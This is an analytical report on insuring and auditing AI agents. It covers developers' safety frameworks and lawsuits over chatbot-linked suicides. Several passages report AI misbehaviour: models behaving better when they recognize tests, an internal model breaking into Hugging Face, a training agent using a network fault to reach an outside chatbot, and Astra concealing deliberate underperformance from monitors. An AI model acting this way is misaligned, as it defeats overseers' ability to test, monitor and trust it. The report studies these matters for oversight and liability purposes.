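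A harder problem is that researchers have found frontier models can often recognize a test, and they might then behave better than they do with customers. More tests of the same kind would not help, because they too would measure only how the model behaves when tested. AIUC tests agents in the live system, which removes some clues, but a stream of simulated attacks may still look unusual. Insurers could check for a difference by comparing test results with logs of real conversations. If an agent invented facts in 1 percent of real calls but only 0.1 percent of test calls, insurers would know not to trust the tests.

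### Agents that change between inspections

An AI agent can change much more between inspections than a boiler does. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, or eightfold in a year. A company that keeps adopting the newest model could have a very different agent by its next annual audit.

The quarterly tests help with this, and AIUC also revises the standard each quarter. Between tests, the company must have someone approve important changes, such as a new model, new instructions to the model or the removal of a safeguard. It must also test the agent internally before those changes take effect.

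These rules work only if the company knows about the change, but a developer may update the model behind a certified agent without changing the model's name or telling customers. AIUC's submission lists a new model version among the changes that should lead to a fresh assessment, and calls for consistent notices from developers.

A company can look for silent updates by running the same tests every day. If an agent normally fails 1 percent of them, about 1,000 tests would give an 80 percent chance of detecting that the rate had doubled. This works well for common mistakes, but if the normal rate is 1 in 100,000, the company would need about a million tests for the same chance. An update that made a rare but expensive failure more likely could therefore easily go unnoticed.

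### Access to models and continuous monitoring

The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argued in June 2026 that restricted models and saturated benchmarks leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and it is saturated when the best models all score near the top. If every model scores 99 percent, the scores won't help an insurer decide which customers to charge more.

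Restricted access is an obstacle for anyone insuring a frontier developer. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic at first limited who could use it, which gave software companies time to repair the flaws, but insurers without access could not test the model themselves.

The objection is weaker for businesses that use AI. An insurer can test a customer's agent without access to the model's internals, and it can inspect the surrounding software directly. Sensiba says AIUC-1 auditors must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. Better access for outside testers could reduce the remaining uncertainty, and Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers offer meaningfully lower premiums to customers who grant it.

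Trout and colleagues also want insurers to monitor agents continuously. Developers and cloud companies already know which model version a customer uses, which tools the agent calls and how often safeguards block a request. With this data, an insurer could see that a customer-support agent had started giving financial advice, and respond before the policy came up for renewal. It could also charge by use, as some car insurers charge by mileage. But this depends on partnerships between insurers and developers, which Trout and colleagues expect only in a second stage of the market, after insurers have learned from labor-intensive audits. They hope insurers will learn several years' worth of lessons from those audits faster than they did in cyber insurance.

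Their evidence that monitoring reduces losses comes from cyber insurance. The gap in loss ratios between the best and worst quartiles of large American cyber insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware surged. They attribute this partly to better selection and loss control. But sorting insurers by their results will always produce a gap, even if the best quartile was just lucky, and luck matters more when losses are volatile. A more relevant German survey found that losses among insured businesses rose by about 70 percent over four years, compared with 250 percent across the economy, though the insured businesses may have been more careful to begin with.

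Competition could make inspections less thorough. Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, lists a rival to AIUC that asks 30 questions about an agent, runs just over 100 tests and promises a result within 24 hours. An agent that passed 100 tests out of 100 could still have a failure rate of up to 3 percent. A quick inspection may be sensible for a small policy, since thousands of tests could cost more than the premium. But if large customers also prefer it, AIUC will have a reason to make its own inspection less demanding, as cyber insurers did with their questionnaires.

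### AIUC's stake and the evidence on losses

Zeltser objects in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. The company seeking the certificate chooses its auditor and which agent to submit. He compares this to credit rating agencies, whose customers paid them for ratings that proved too generous before the 2008 financial crisis. ElevenLabs also helps write the parts of the standard on voice agents.

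AIUC's founders reply that lenient certification would cost them money, because they would bear losses from the agents they certified. The strength of this reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Other insurers back its policies, and Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with one of its founders, describes cover arranged through Lloyd's of London. If those insurers pay most of the claims, AIUC's main risk is that they will stop working with it. That gives AIUC a reason to be strict, but the threat is distant, since it could collect fees for years before a large claim. The insurers have a more immediate reason to check its work.

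AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few testers or methods can create "correlated false confidence". AIUC's own success could have this effect, because if hundreds of companies passed the same tests and those tests missed a fault in a popular model, all their insurers could face claims at once.

Insurers would most like to know whether certified agents cause fewer losses. Trout and colleagues expect early audits to help show which controls reduce losses. By their broad measure, AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew about 350 percent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the period. They call the data too noisy for strong conclusions. The figures also cover AI use in general, and AIUC launched only in 2025, so certification can't explain much of the fall.

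Insurers will be slow to learn from claims whether certification reduces them. At the claim rate in the example of human checks on AI's work, an insurer would again need about 94,000 policy-years to detect that certification had halved claims. With 1,000 policies, half of them for certified agents, that would take 94 years. Insurers could learn much sooner by comparing mistakes in the logs of certified and uncertified agents, if customers share the logs and the agents do similar work.

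## Whether developers' safety frameworks amount to an engineering code

AIUC's auditors rely on developers' own tests for the most severe dangers. An insurer that wants to cover those dangers must therefore judge the rules developers use to decide whether a model is safe enough. The largest developers publish these rules as safety frameworks.

An engineering code, such as the one for boilers, uses a measurable property to set a safe operating limit, so different inspectors reach the same verdict. The limit includes a margin that engineers have adjusted after failures. Safety frameworks are similar in that they set capability thresholds and require stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. They differ from an engineering code in how developers decide whether a test result means a model has reached a threshold, and which safeguards that threshold requires.

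### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* prohibits releasing a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous ability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs such safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

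Astra was the first model to reach this level. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of testing, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability. OpenAI tightened security and paused any work with Astra that did not meet the new controls. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the classification.

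The process began with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent, but it might have seen some answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only that summer. Astra succeeded far more often than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra made a file that ran commands on the computer when opened in the browser, and it gave an ordinary user's account full control of the operating system.

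The next step required judgment, because no score on either test corresponds to Critical. OpenAI had to decide whether success against a browser and an operating system showed that Astra could break into "many" systems, and how well protected a system must be to count as hardened. Its conclusion looks sound, but another developer could have rated Astra only High on the same results. The Michael Dukakis Institute objects that OpenAI both wrote the threshold and did the assessment, so outsiders can't tell whether "Critical" matches any other developer's level. It wants a public registry of models that have crossed such thresholds, with the supporting tests.

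The choice of safeguards involved even more judgment. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. That is a large improvement, but the framework doesn't set a required refusal rate. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 20 different tricks would have about an 83 percent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Other safeguards, such as software that screens conversations, would stop some of these attacks, so the true chance of success is lower. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says the framework's sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance.

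At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI released Astra on September 3.

OpenAI gave itself a margin of 25 days by acting on August 7, before it was sure. But this kind of margin works only if someone suspects a model is dangerous. In July another OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A boiler's safety factor gives some protection against underestimates because it applies to every boiler, including those that look sound.

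### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, looked more like a code. It defined capability levels, set out the safeguards each would require and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that the thresholds proved "far more ambiguous" than Anthropic had expected. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy, which it describes as voluntary, with a version that separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry (Anthropic 2026).

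Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes regular risk reports and rules for their outside review. A reviewer can find a gap in a report's reasoning, but doing so is closer to refereeing a scientific paper than to measuring a plate. The policy also changes quickly. It reached version 3.4 in July, less than five months after version 3.0, so an insurer that made cover conditional on following it would have to specify which version.

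The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and uses tests with alert thresholds. The alerts should go off before a model reaches a critical level, which makes them more like a planned safety margin than OpenAI's decision in August was. But Google chooses the tests and how early the alerts should come, and it has no long record of failures to guide those choices.

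### Safety cases

OpenAI has also begun to work toward safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, requires a safety review of a model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that the company may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence falls short.

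Suppose a developer wants to show that a model in training cannot reach the internet. It might argue that the model would have to get through three barriers, and offer evidence that each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three barriers fail together once in a million attempts. But if half of each barrier's failures come from one flaw that opens all three, all three barriers fail together about once in 200 attempts. A reviewer should therefore spend much more time looking for shared flaws than checking the figure for each barrier.

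A safety case suits an industry that has no code, because each developer can argue from its own design. This flexibility is a drawback for an insurer, because two competent reviewers may weigh the same evidence differently. OpenAI says it is building toward safety cases, but doubts they can easily become as rigorous as those in aviation, because models behave in more complex ways with each new level of ability.

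### From management procedure to technical rule

Other documents on AI safety range from advice on how to run a company to specific technical requirements. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a voluntary guide to governing, identifying, measuring and managing risks. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages AI, and auditors can certify that a company meets it. Two auditors could agree that a company reviews its risks regularly without knowing whether its model is dangerous. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, lists ISO 42001 among its influences.

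The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Developers that sign it agree to define measurable levels of risk, decide which are acceptable and allow a safety margin. But they choose the levels and the margin themselves, whereas the ASME Boiler Code supplied the numbers. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document based mainly on the EU code, includes placeholders for a developer to fill in.

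| Document | What it specifies | What an inspector can establish |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Activities for managing risk | Whether the company follows the advice |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system | Whether the company has the required procedures |
| EU code of practice | Risk levels and margins that the developer chooses | Whether the developer set limits and kept to them |
| Developers' frameworks | Thresholds and safeguards, mostly in words | Whether the developer followed its own process |
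| AIUC-1 | Specific controls and tests for AI agents | Whether the controls are in place |
| ASME Boiler Code | A formula for the highest safe pressure | Whether the boiler is within the limit |

OpenAI has suggested tracking progress more exactly with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model scores lower. The suggestion was part of OpenAI's November 30, 2026 proposal that AI should have "evolving limits" relative to people, and that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

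Two inspectors who ran the same model on the same text would get the same perplexity, as a code requires. But they couldn't tell from the score whether the model will obey a security rule or help a criminal, so a safe limit can't rest on perplexity alone. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits. That is somewhat harsh, since a perplexity threshold would be harder to fudge than a verbal one. However, the two principles he quotes contain no numbers.

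### What an auditor can check

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York's RAISE Act will require published frameworks from January 2027. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 adds annual independent audits from 2028. GovAI notes that developers' voluntary frameworks were a foundation for the California and New York laws and for the EU's AI Act. Lawmakers made existing practice compulsory, as states did with boilers, but the practice differs from one AI company to the next.

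An auditor can check whether a developer kept its promises, for instance by reading logs to see that monitoring was running, and could also repeat some of the tests. But no auditor can measure whether a developer has "sufficiently" minimized a risk when the developer decides what is sufficient. This gives developers a reason to make vague commitments. It is much harder to fault a company for responding slowly to an alarm if it promised a prompt response than if it promised to respond within 30 minutes. Insurers could counter this by offering better terms for precise commitments.

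Auditors also need to know which models the rules cover. OpenAI applies its Frontier Governance Framework to released models and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the danger is that they could get around human oversight. The model that broke into Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They work in a secure area on site, under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. They will see far more evidence than an insurer's questionnaire could collect, but they still have no agreed standard for what counts as passing.

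OpenAI also supports two California bills on independent assessment, one of which would set standards for AI auditors. CSIS wants governments to license independent verifiers and, at the same time, speed up work on standards those verifiers can audit against. If governments only licensed them, the verifiers would be qualified but would still have to audit each developer against its own safety framework.

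### Whether safety training carries over

A code also needs methods that work reliably. The same plate thickness is enough in different factories, but a model that behaves well in one situation may not do so in the next.

Experiments at Anthropic on older Claude models had mixed results. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. This is encouraging, because giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. But when they trained a model on cases much like the test, its scores improved on that test but not on separate audits. An insurer that saw only the test score could not tell which kind of training produced it. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

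OpenAI's tests of Astra raise the same question. The company took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. But Astra's training had concentrated on respecting security restrictions, so this result is weaker evidence about dangers OpenAI had not considered. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a broader simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehavior about half as often as Sol.

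Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol. It was less likely to write down incriminating reasoning, and when testers told it to avoid detection, it could hide that it was deliberately underperforming on a test. So one safeguard improved while another got worse. In the boiler formula, a weaker seam lowers the permitted pressure by a known amount. Developers have no such formula for how much better a model must behave to make up for being harder to monitor.

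### Whether inspection can come before the code

CSIS compares insuring AI today to selling fire insurance without knowing whether wood burns more easily than brick. On this view, insurers cannot enforce standards that engineers have not settled. Trout points to insurers that enforced private safety codes and paid for safety research, which suggests that insurers can help settle those standards. The history of boiler insurance supports him, since Hartford inspected boilers for 22 years before it issued its own standards. But Trout also notes critics' examples of insurers encouraging customers to tick boxes, and cyber insurers' inspections were mostly too superficial to teach them much.

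Which view is right probably depends on what the insurer inspects. Hartford's inspectors kept seeing the same kinds of defects, so lessons from one decade were useful in the next. The software that controls what a business's AI agent can access changes less than the model does, and many agents need similar controls, so inspections could produce lasting rules for it. CSIS's objection is stronger for the behavior of a frontier model, because developers may replace the model before insurers have learned how it fails.

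### Practices that are almost codified

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI adopted some rules that an inspector could apply without much judgment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several of them:

- Software that runs code written by a model must run in isolation.
- A break-in at one service must not be enough, by itself, to reach the internet.
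- Programs should have fewer standing privileges, which are permissions that stay switched on when nobody needs them.
- If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they should pause the activity.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring behind these alerts adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covers. The company also has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An inspector could check that figure by ordering a halt and timing it.

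Precise rules also make failures easier to see. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a fault in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but according to 日本時事新聞 it took about two and a half hours to stop the job. If this was a top-priority alert, the response was far too slow under OpenAI's own rule. OpenAI later added blocks in two independent layers.

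Nobody has a record of failures showing that a 30-minute response limit is fast enough, and a model could steal a lot of data in that time. The first ASME code also began largely as a record of what careful companies already did. Insurers with several developers as customers could compare response times with the damage that followed, and tighten the limit if necessary.

Another advantage of limits on access is that they can work even when safety training has failed. They are most useful while a model is isolated. Once staff and customers start using it, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behavior and on software that screens for misuse, and it has no comparable numerical limits for either.

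## Proving causation in lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

Developers have no agreed limits on what a model may tell its users. A developer may owe nothing for harm that follows a conversation unless someone can prove that the model caused it. If developers rarely have to pay, their liability insurers have little reason to ask for safer models. Families who blame chatbots for suicides are now finding out how hard it is to prove causation.

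### The two parts of causation

To win damages in an American court, a plaintiff usually has to prove two kinds of causation. "But-for" causation means that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Proximate cause means that the harm is closely enough connected to that conduct to hold the defendant liable. Suppose a tree falls on a bus that was there at that moment only because the driver had been speeding. The speeding is a but-for cause of the passengers' injuries, but it doesn't make trees more likely to fall, so a court would probably not hold the driver liable.

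California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The conduct need not be the only cause, but it generally isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The plaintiff has to show that it more likely than not caused the harm.

An engineer investigating a burst boiler could measure the plates, look for a crack and calculate the pressure at which sound metal would have failed, because steel of a given strength and thickness behaves much the same in every boiler. A chatbot may leave a full record of its conversation with a person who died by suicide, which is more evidence than most boilers left of the hour before they burst. But investigators have no formula for working out from that record whether the chatbot caused the death, because two people can respond very differently to the same words.

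Suicide also raises a problem of proximate cause. Courts have traditionally treated it as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation between the defendant's conduct and the death. They make exceptions, for example when a hospital had custody of the person.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk with characters played by a language model. He became deeply attached to one of them, withdrew from other activities and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

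In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including defective design, negligence and failure to warn. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway decided only whether they would support the claims if Garcia could prove them.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case because users have a right to receive the characters' words. At that point in the case, Judge Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the model's output is speech. The free-speech group FIRE, in its discussion of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, calls her analysis cursory and points out that the First Amendment has blocked similar claims against other media for decades.

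Character Technologies also argued that its app was a service, to which strict product liability does not apply. Under strict liability, a plaintiff must prove a defect but not carelessness. Conway treated the app as a product only for claims that arose from its design, such as characters that imitate human mannerisms, rather than from the ideas it expressed. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the ruling in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. An early ruling by one trial judge doesn't bind other courts.

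That distinction would have made causation harder to prove at trial. Garcia would have had to show that the app's design, and not just the words on the screen, led to the death. She alleged, among other defects, that the app did not confirm users' ages. But the app was then rated for ages 12 and over, so a check that enforced the rating would have let Sewell in.

The claim over missing warnings depended on what Sewell's mother, Garcia, would have done if she had known the danger. She said she would have kept him off the app, and Conway accepted this for the time being. Sewell's parents had taken him to a therapist and later confiscated his phone, which suggests that they would have acted on a warning. But the therapist had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and, not knowing about the app, blamed social media. A defense lawyer could have used that diagnosis to argue that something else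 caused the death.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no jury weighed this evidence. The law professor Eric Goldman had warned in a comment on Conway's order that such early victories might encourage more lawsuits while giving plaintiffs false hope (Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*).

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, they bring seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. They allege that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, drew him away from his family and gave him information and encouragement that contributed to his death.

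The plaintiffs' case rests partly on timing. They say that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced a rule to refuse conversations about self-harm with an instruction to keep talking, and that it loosened its rules again in February 2025. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. This is consistent with the new rules making him more dependent on ChatGPT, but a teenager whose illness was getting worse might also have turned to it more often.

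OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, the company cites Adam's statements that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* reports that the company also says the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

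An earlier illness makes it harder for a jury to be confident that the person would have lived but for the chatbot, though it doesn't settle the question. Someone who has had suicidal thoughts for years may be more easily harmed by a bad conversation, and might have recovered without it.

OpenAI's other defenses mostly concern who should be held responsible. It lists misuse and "unforeseeable use" among the possible causes, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*. Its terms require parental consent for users under 18, prohibit questions about self-harm, and limit its liability. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

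The terms may help the family as well as OpenAI, because a company that forbids a use has thought of it, which makes it hard to call that use unforeseeable. California also generally lets minors cancel contracts.

OpenAI has also invoked Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. Courts have not settled whether the law covers text that a company's own model generates.

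In February 2026 a judge combined the management of *Raine* and 11 other cases and paused them until a new judge took over (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI had supported the move, and the Raines had opposed it. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By December 1 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). They were still pending, so causation in *Raine* remained undecided.

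Combining the cases should reduce conflicting rulings, but only within California's courts. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a separate case over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). Unlike a user, a victim like the mother never agreed to the chatbot's terms, so they do not bind her.

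### What a chat log can and cannot prove

A chat log can show the exact words a user read and when, whereas a worker with an asbestos disease might have to remember which company's products he handled thirty years earlier. The log can also help show what the developer knew. According to the complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

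Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, expect that AI harms will generally be traceable to particular systems. They are probably right about many chatbot cases, since nobody disputes which chatbot Adam used. But identifying the chatbot doesn't prove that it caused his death, which might have happened without it.

Each side can also choose passages that suit its case. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that OpenAI says the Raines' original complaint quoted selectively and has given the court the full transcripts under seal. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, a Lebanese father says that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his 15-year-old son's sessions with ChatGPT. That count doesn't show how the conversations affected him.

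People harmed by someone else's chatbot conversations may not have the logs. In April 2026 a woman who said she was in danger from her former partner had to get a court to order OpenAI to hand over his chats (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*).

Statistics could help with the but-for question only if they compare the right groups. The Raines' lawyers quote Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and still died. He apparently got this figure by multiplying the number of suicides by the share of the world's population that uses ChatGPT, so it would be the same even if the chatbot didn't affect anyone's risk.

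Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that out of every 100,000 vulnerable users, 10 a year would die by suicide with a safer chatbot and 15 with the existing one. The existing design would then be responsible for 5 of the 15 deaths. From these figures alone, the chance that it caused any particular death is one in three, so all 15 families would lose. If 25 died with the existing design, the chance would be 15 in 25, or 60 percent, and all 25 could win, including 10 whose relatives would have died anyway. If R is the death rate with the existing design divided by the rate with the safer one, the chance for each family is

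(R − 1) / R

The probability that a chatbot caused a given suicide passes 50 percent when R, the relative risk, is greater than 2. American courts have often used such reasoning in cases over drugs and chemicals. A developer could therefore owe nothing for a design that raised the risk by half, but be liable for every death if the design more than doubled it. The chat log could still change that probability in an individual case.

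### Proving that a safer design would have helped

The Raines argue that OpenAI already had a safer design. They say ChatGPT could end conversations automatically and did so for requests that would infringe copyright, but not for requests about self-harm. They also cite clinicians who recommended in September 2025 that the chatbot respond to suicidal thoughts by saying it is not human and directing the person to someone they trust or, in the United States, to the 988 crisis line.

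According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), one of the plaintiffs' arguments is that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. California has a second test, under which the developer has to show that its design's benefits outweighed its risks, but only after the plaintiff proves that the design caused the injury.

A plaintiff would need a lot of material from the developer:

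- the exact model, instructions and safety software in use on each date
- the results of any tests that compared the old rules with the new ones
- the alternatives that staff proposed, and the reasons managers gave for rejecting them
- rates of flagged messages before and after each change, across many users
- a preserved copy of the model, so that experts can run it again

With that copy, an expert could feed the logged messages to the model under the safer rules and see how it replied. This would not show what the person would have done next. A refusal might have led Adam to talk to his parents, or to another chatbot. The replay also becomes less informative after the first changed reply, because a real user would have answered that reply differently.

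Experiments on many users could provide better evidence of the average effect than one family's timeline. A developer could, for instance, randomly assign users one of two reasonable crisis messages and compare how many in each group went on to contact a crisis line, although that is only a rough proxy for survival.

### Dividing responsibility among several companies

Many harms involve a developer, a deployer and a user. In *Garcia*, the plaintiff also blamed a supplier, Google, which she alleged had contributed technology and computing power to Character.AI. Judge Conway allowed claims against Google to proceed, both as the maker of a component and for assisting Character.AI's alleged wrongdoing.

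In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held a chatbot's deployer, Air Canada, responsible for the chatbot's wrong advice. The chatbot had told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, without having to ask who built the chatbot. Causation was easy to prove, since Moffatt had a screenshot of the advice and his loss was roughly the difference between two fares.

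In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. He says he applied without success for more than 100 jobs with employers that used it. Workday supplied the software and the employers deployed it, but Mobley sued only Workday, so CSIS is imprecise when it describes the case as a test of what happens when a deployer is the defendant. In July 2024 a federal judge ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated the rejection of applicants to it. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40.

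Discrimination law also makes part of the proof easier. Applicants can show that software had a discriminatory effect by comparing rejection rates between groups, without reconstructing every decision.

OpenAI's contracts cap what it owes a business customer at twelve months' fees, so a deployer that loses a large lawsuit has to bear most of the cost itself. CSIS reports that other developers have similar terms and that even large customers often accept them because they have only a few frontier developers to choose from.

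The main exception is copyright, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to cover business customers against intellectual property claims. This makes sense because the developer chose the training material and the customer can't inspect it. Customers also can't inspect a model's tendency to give dangerous advice, but CSIS notes that these promises don't extend to deaths, injuries or discrimination.

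A contractual cap on liability does not stop an injured person outside the contract from suing the developer directly. Weil and Arnold favor letting developers, deployers and users divide liability by contract, but not for harm to outsiders, who had no chance to negotiate.

### The EU's new liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product and covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. A company cannot use contract terms to avoid this liability to victims. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which could include the developer of a model used in someone else's app.

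A victim who presents a plausible case can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

Courts must presume causation if the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

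The rules would help a family like the Raines most with proving a defect, and less with proving that the defect caused the death. A court might hesitate to say that suicide typically follows from a chatbot that keeps talking, in the way that a crash typically follows from failed brakes. The rule on technical complexity is better suited to questions about how a model works than to questions about its user's state of mind. The directive also does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so it would not have helped Moffatt or Mobley.

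In a 2025 study for the European Parliament, the Italian law professor Andrea Bertolini doubted that the directive would change much. He proposed strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. His doubts seem reasonable for small claims, since a victim must still pay lawyers and experts to argue over a defect. In a lawsuit over a death, the right to see a developer's records could make a real difference.

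### What insurers need from the courts

An insurer can price coverage under a strict or lenient liability rule if it knows roughly how often its customers will have to pay. The rulings so far don't make this clear, because they leave open whether the developer, the deployer or a supplier will pay for a given harm. Other insurers also learn little about the cost from confidential settlements such as the one in *Garcia*. Weil and Arnold add that if the law doesn't hold companies liable for the harm they do, premiums will no longer reflect the risk, even where a state makes insurance compulsory.

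Uncertainty about causation can also make fighting lawsuits a better investment than safety. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer faces ten lawsuits a year and has a 40 percent chance of losing $5 million in each, so it expects to pay $20 million a year. A safer design that costs $6 million a year and prevents half the harm would reduce that by $10 million. But spending $3 million on experts who dispute causation might cut the chance of losing to 10 percent, which would reduce it by $15 million. The developer would then expect to pay only $5 million, and the safer design would save just $2.5 million, less than it costs. If experts could not lower the chance of losing, the safer design would be worth buying.

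Liability policies usually pay for the legal defense as well as the damages, so an insurer faces the same choice. It may settle or fight each case without asking for any change to the product.

Lawsuits can still improve safety before anyone wins. After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents of teenagers in distress. The family's lawyers call the changes cosmetic. OpenAI might not have acted as quickly without the case, though the publicity may have mattered more than the expected damages.

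Companies also have a reason not to study the dangers of their own products, since the findings could be used against them in court. In *Garcia*, Conway cited research by Google employees as possible evidence that Google knew Character.AI was defective. Lawyers for hacked companies have discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards failed for much the same reason. The EU's directive penalizes companies for withholding research into their products' dangers, but not for failing to do it. An insurer could make the research a condition of cover, though the results might help someone win a claim the insurer has to pay.

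## AI-run computer intrusions, by accident and by design

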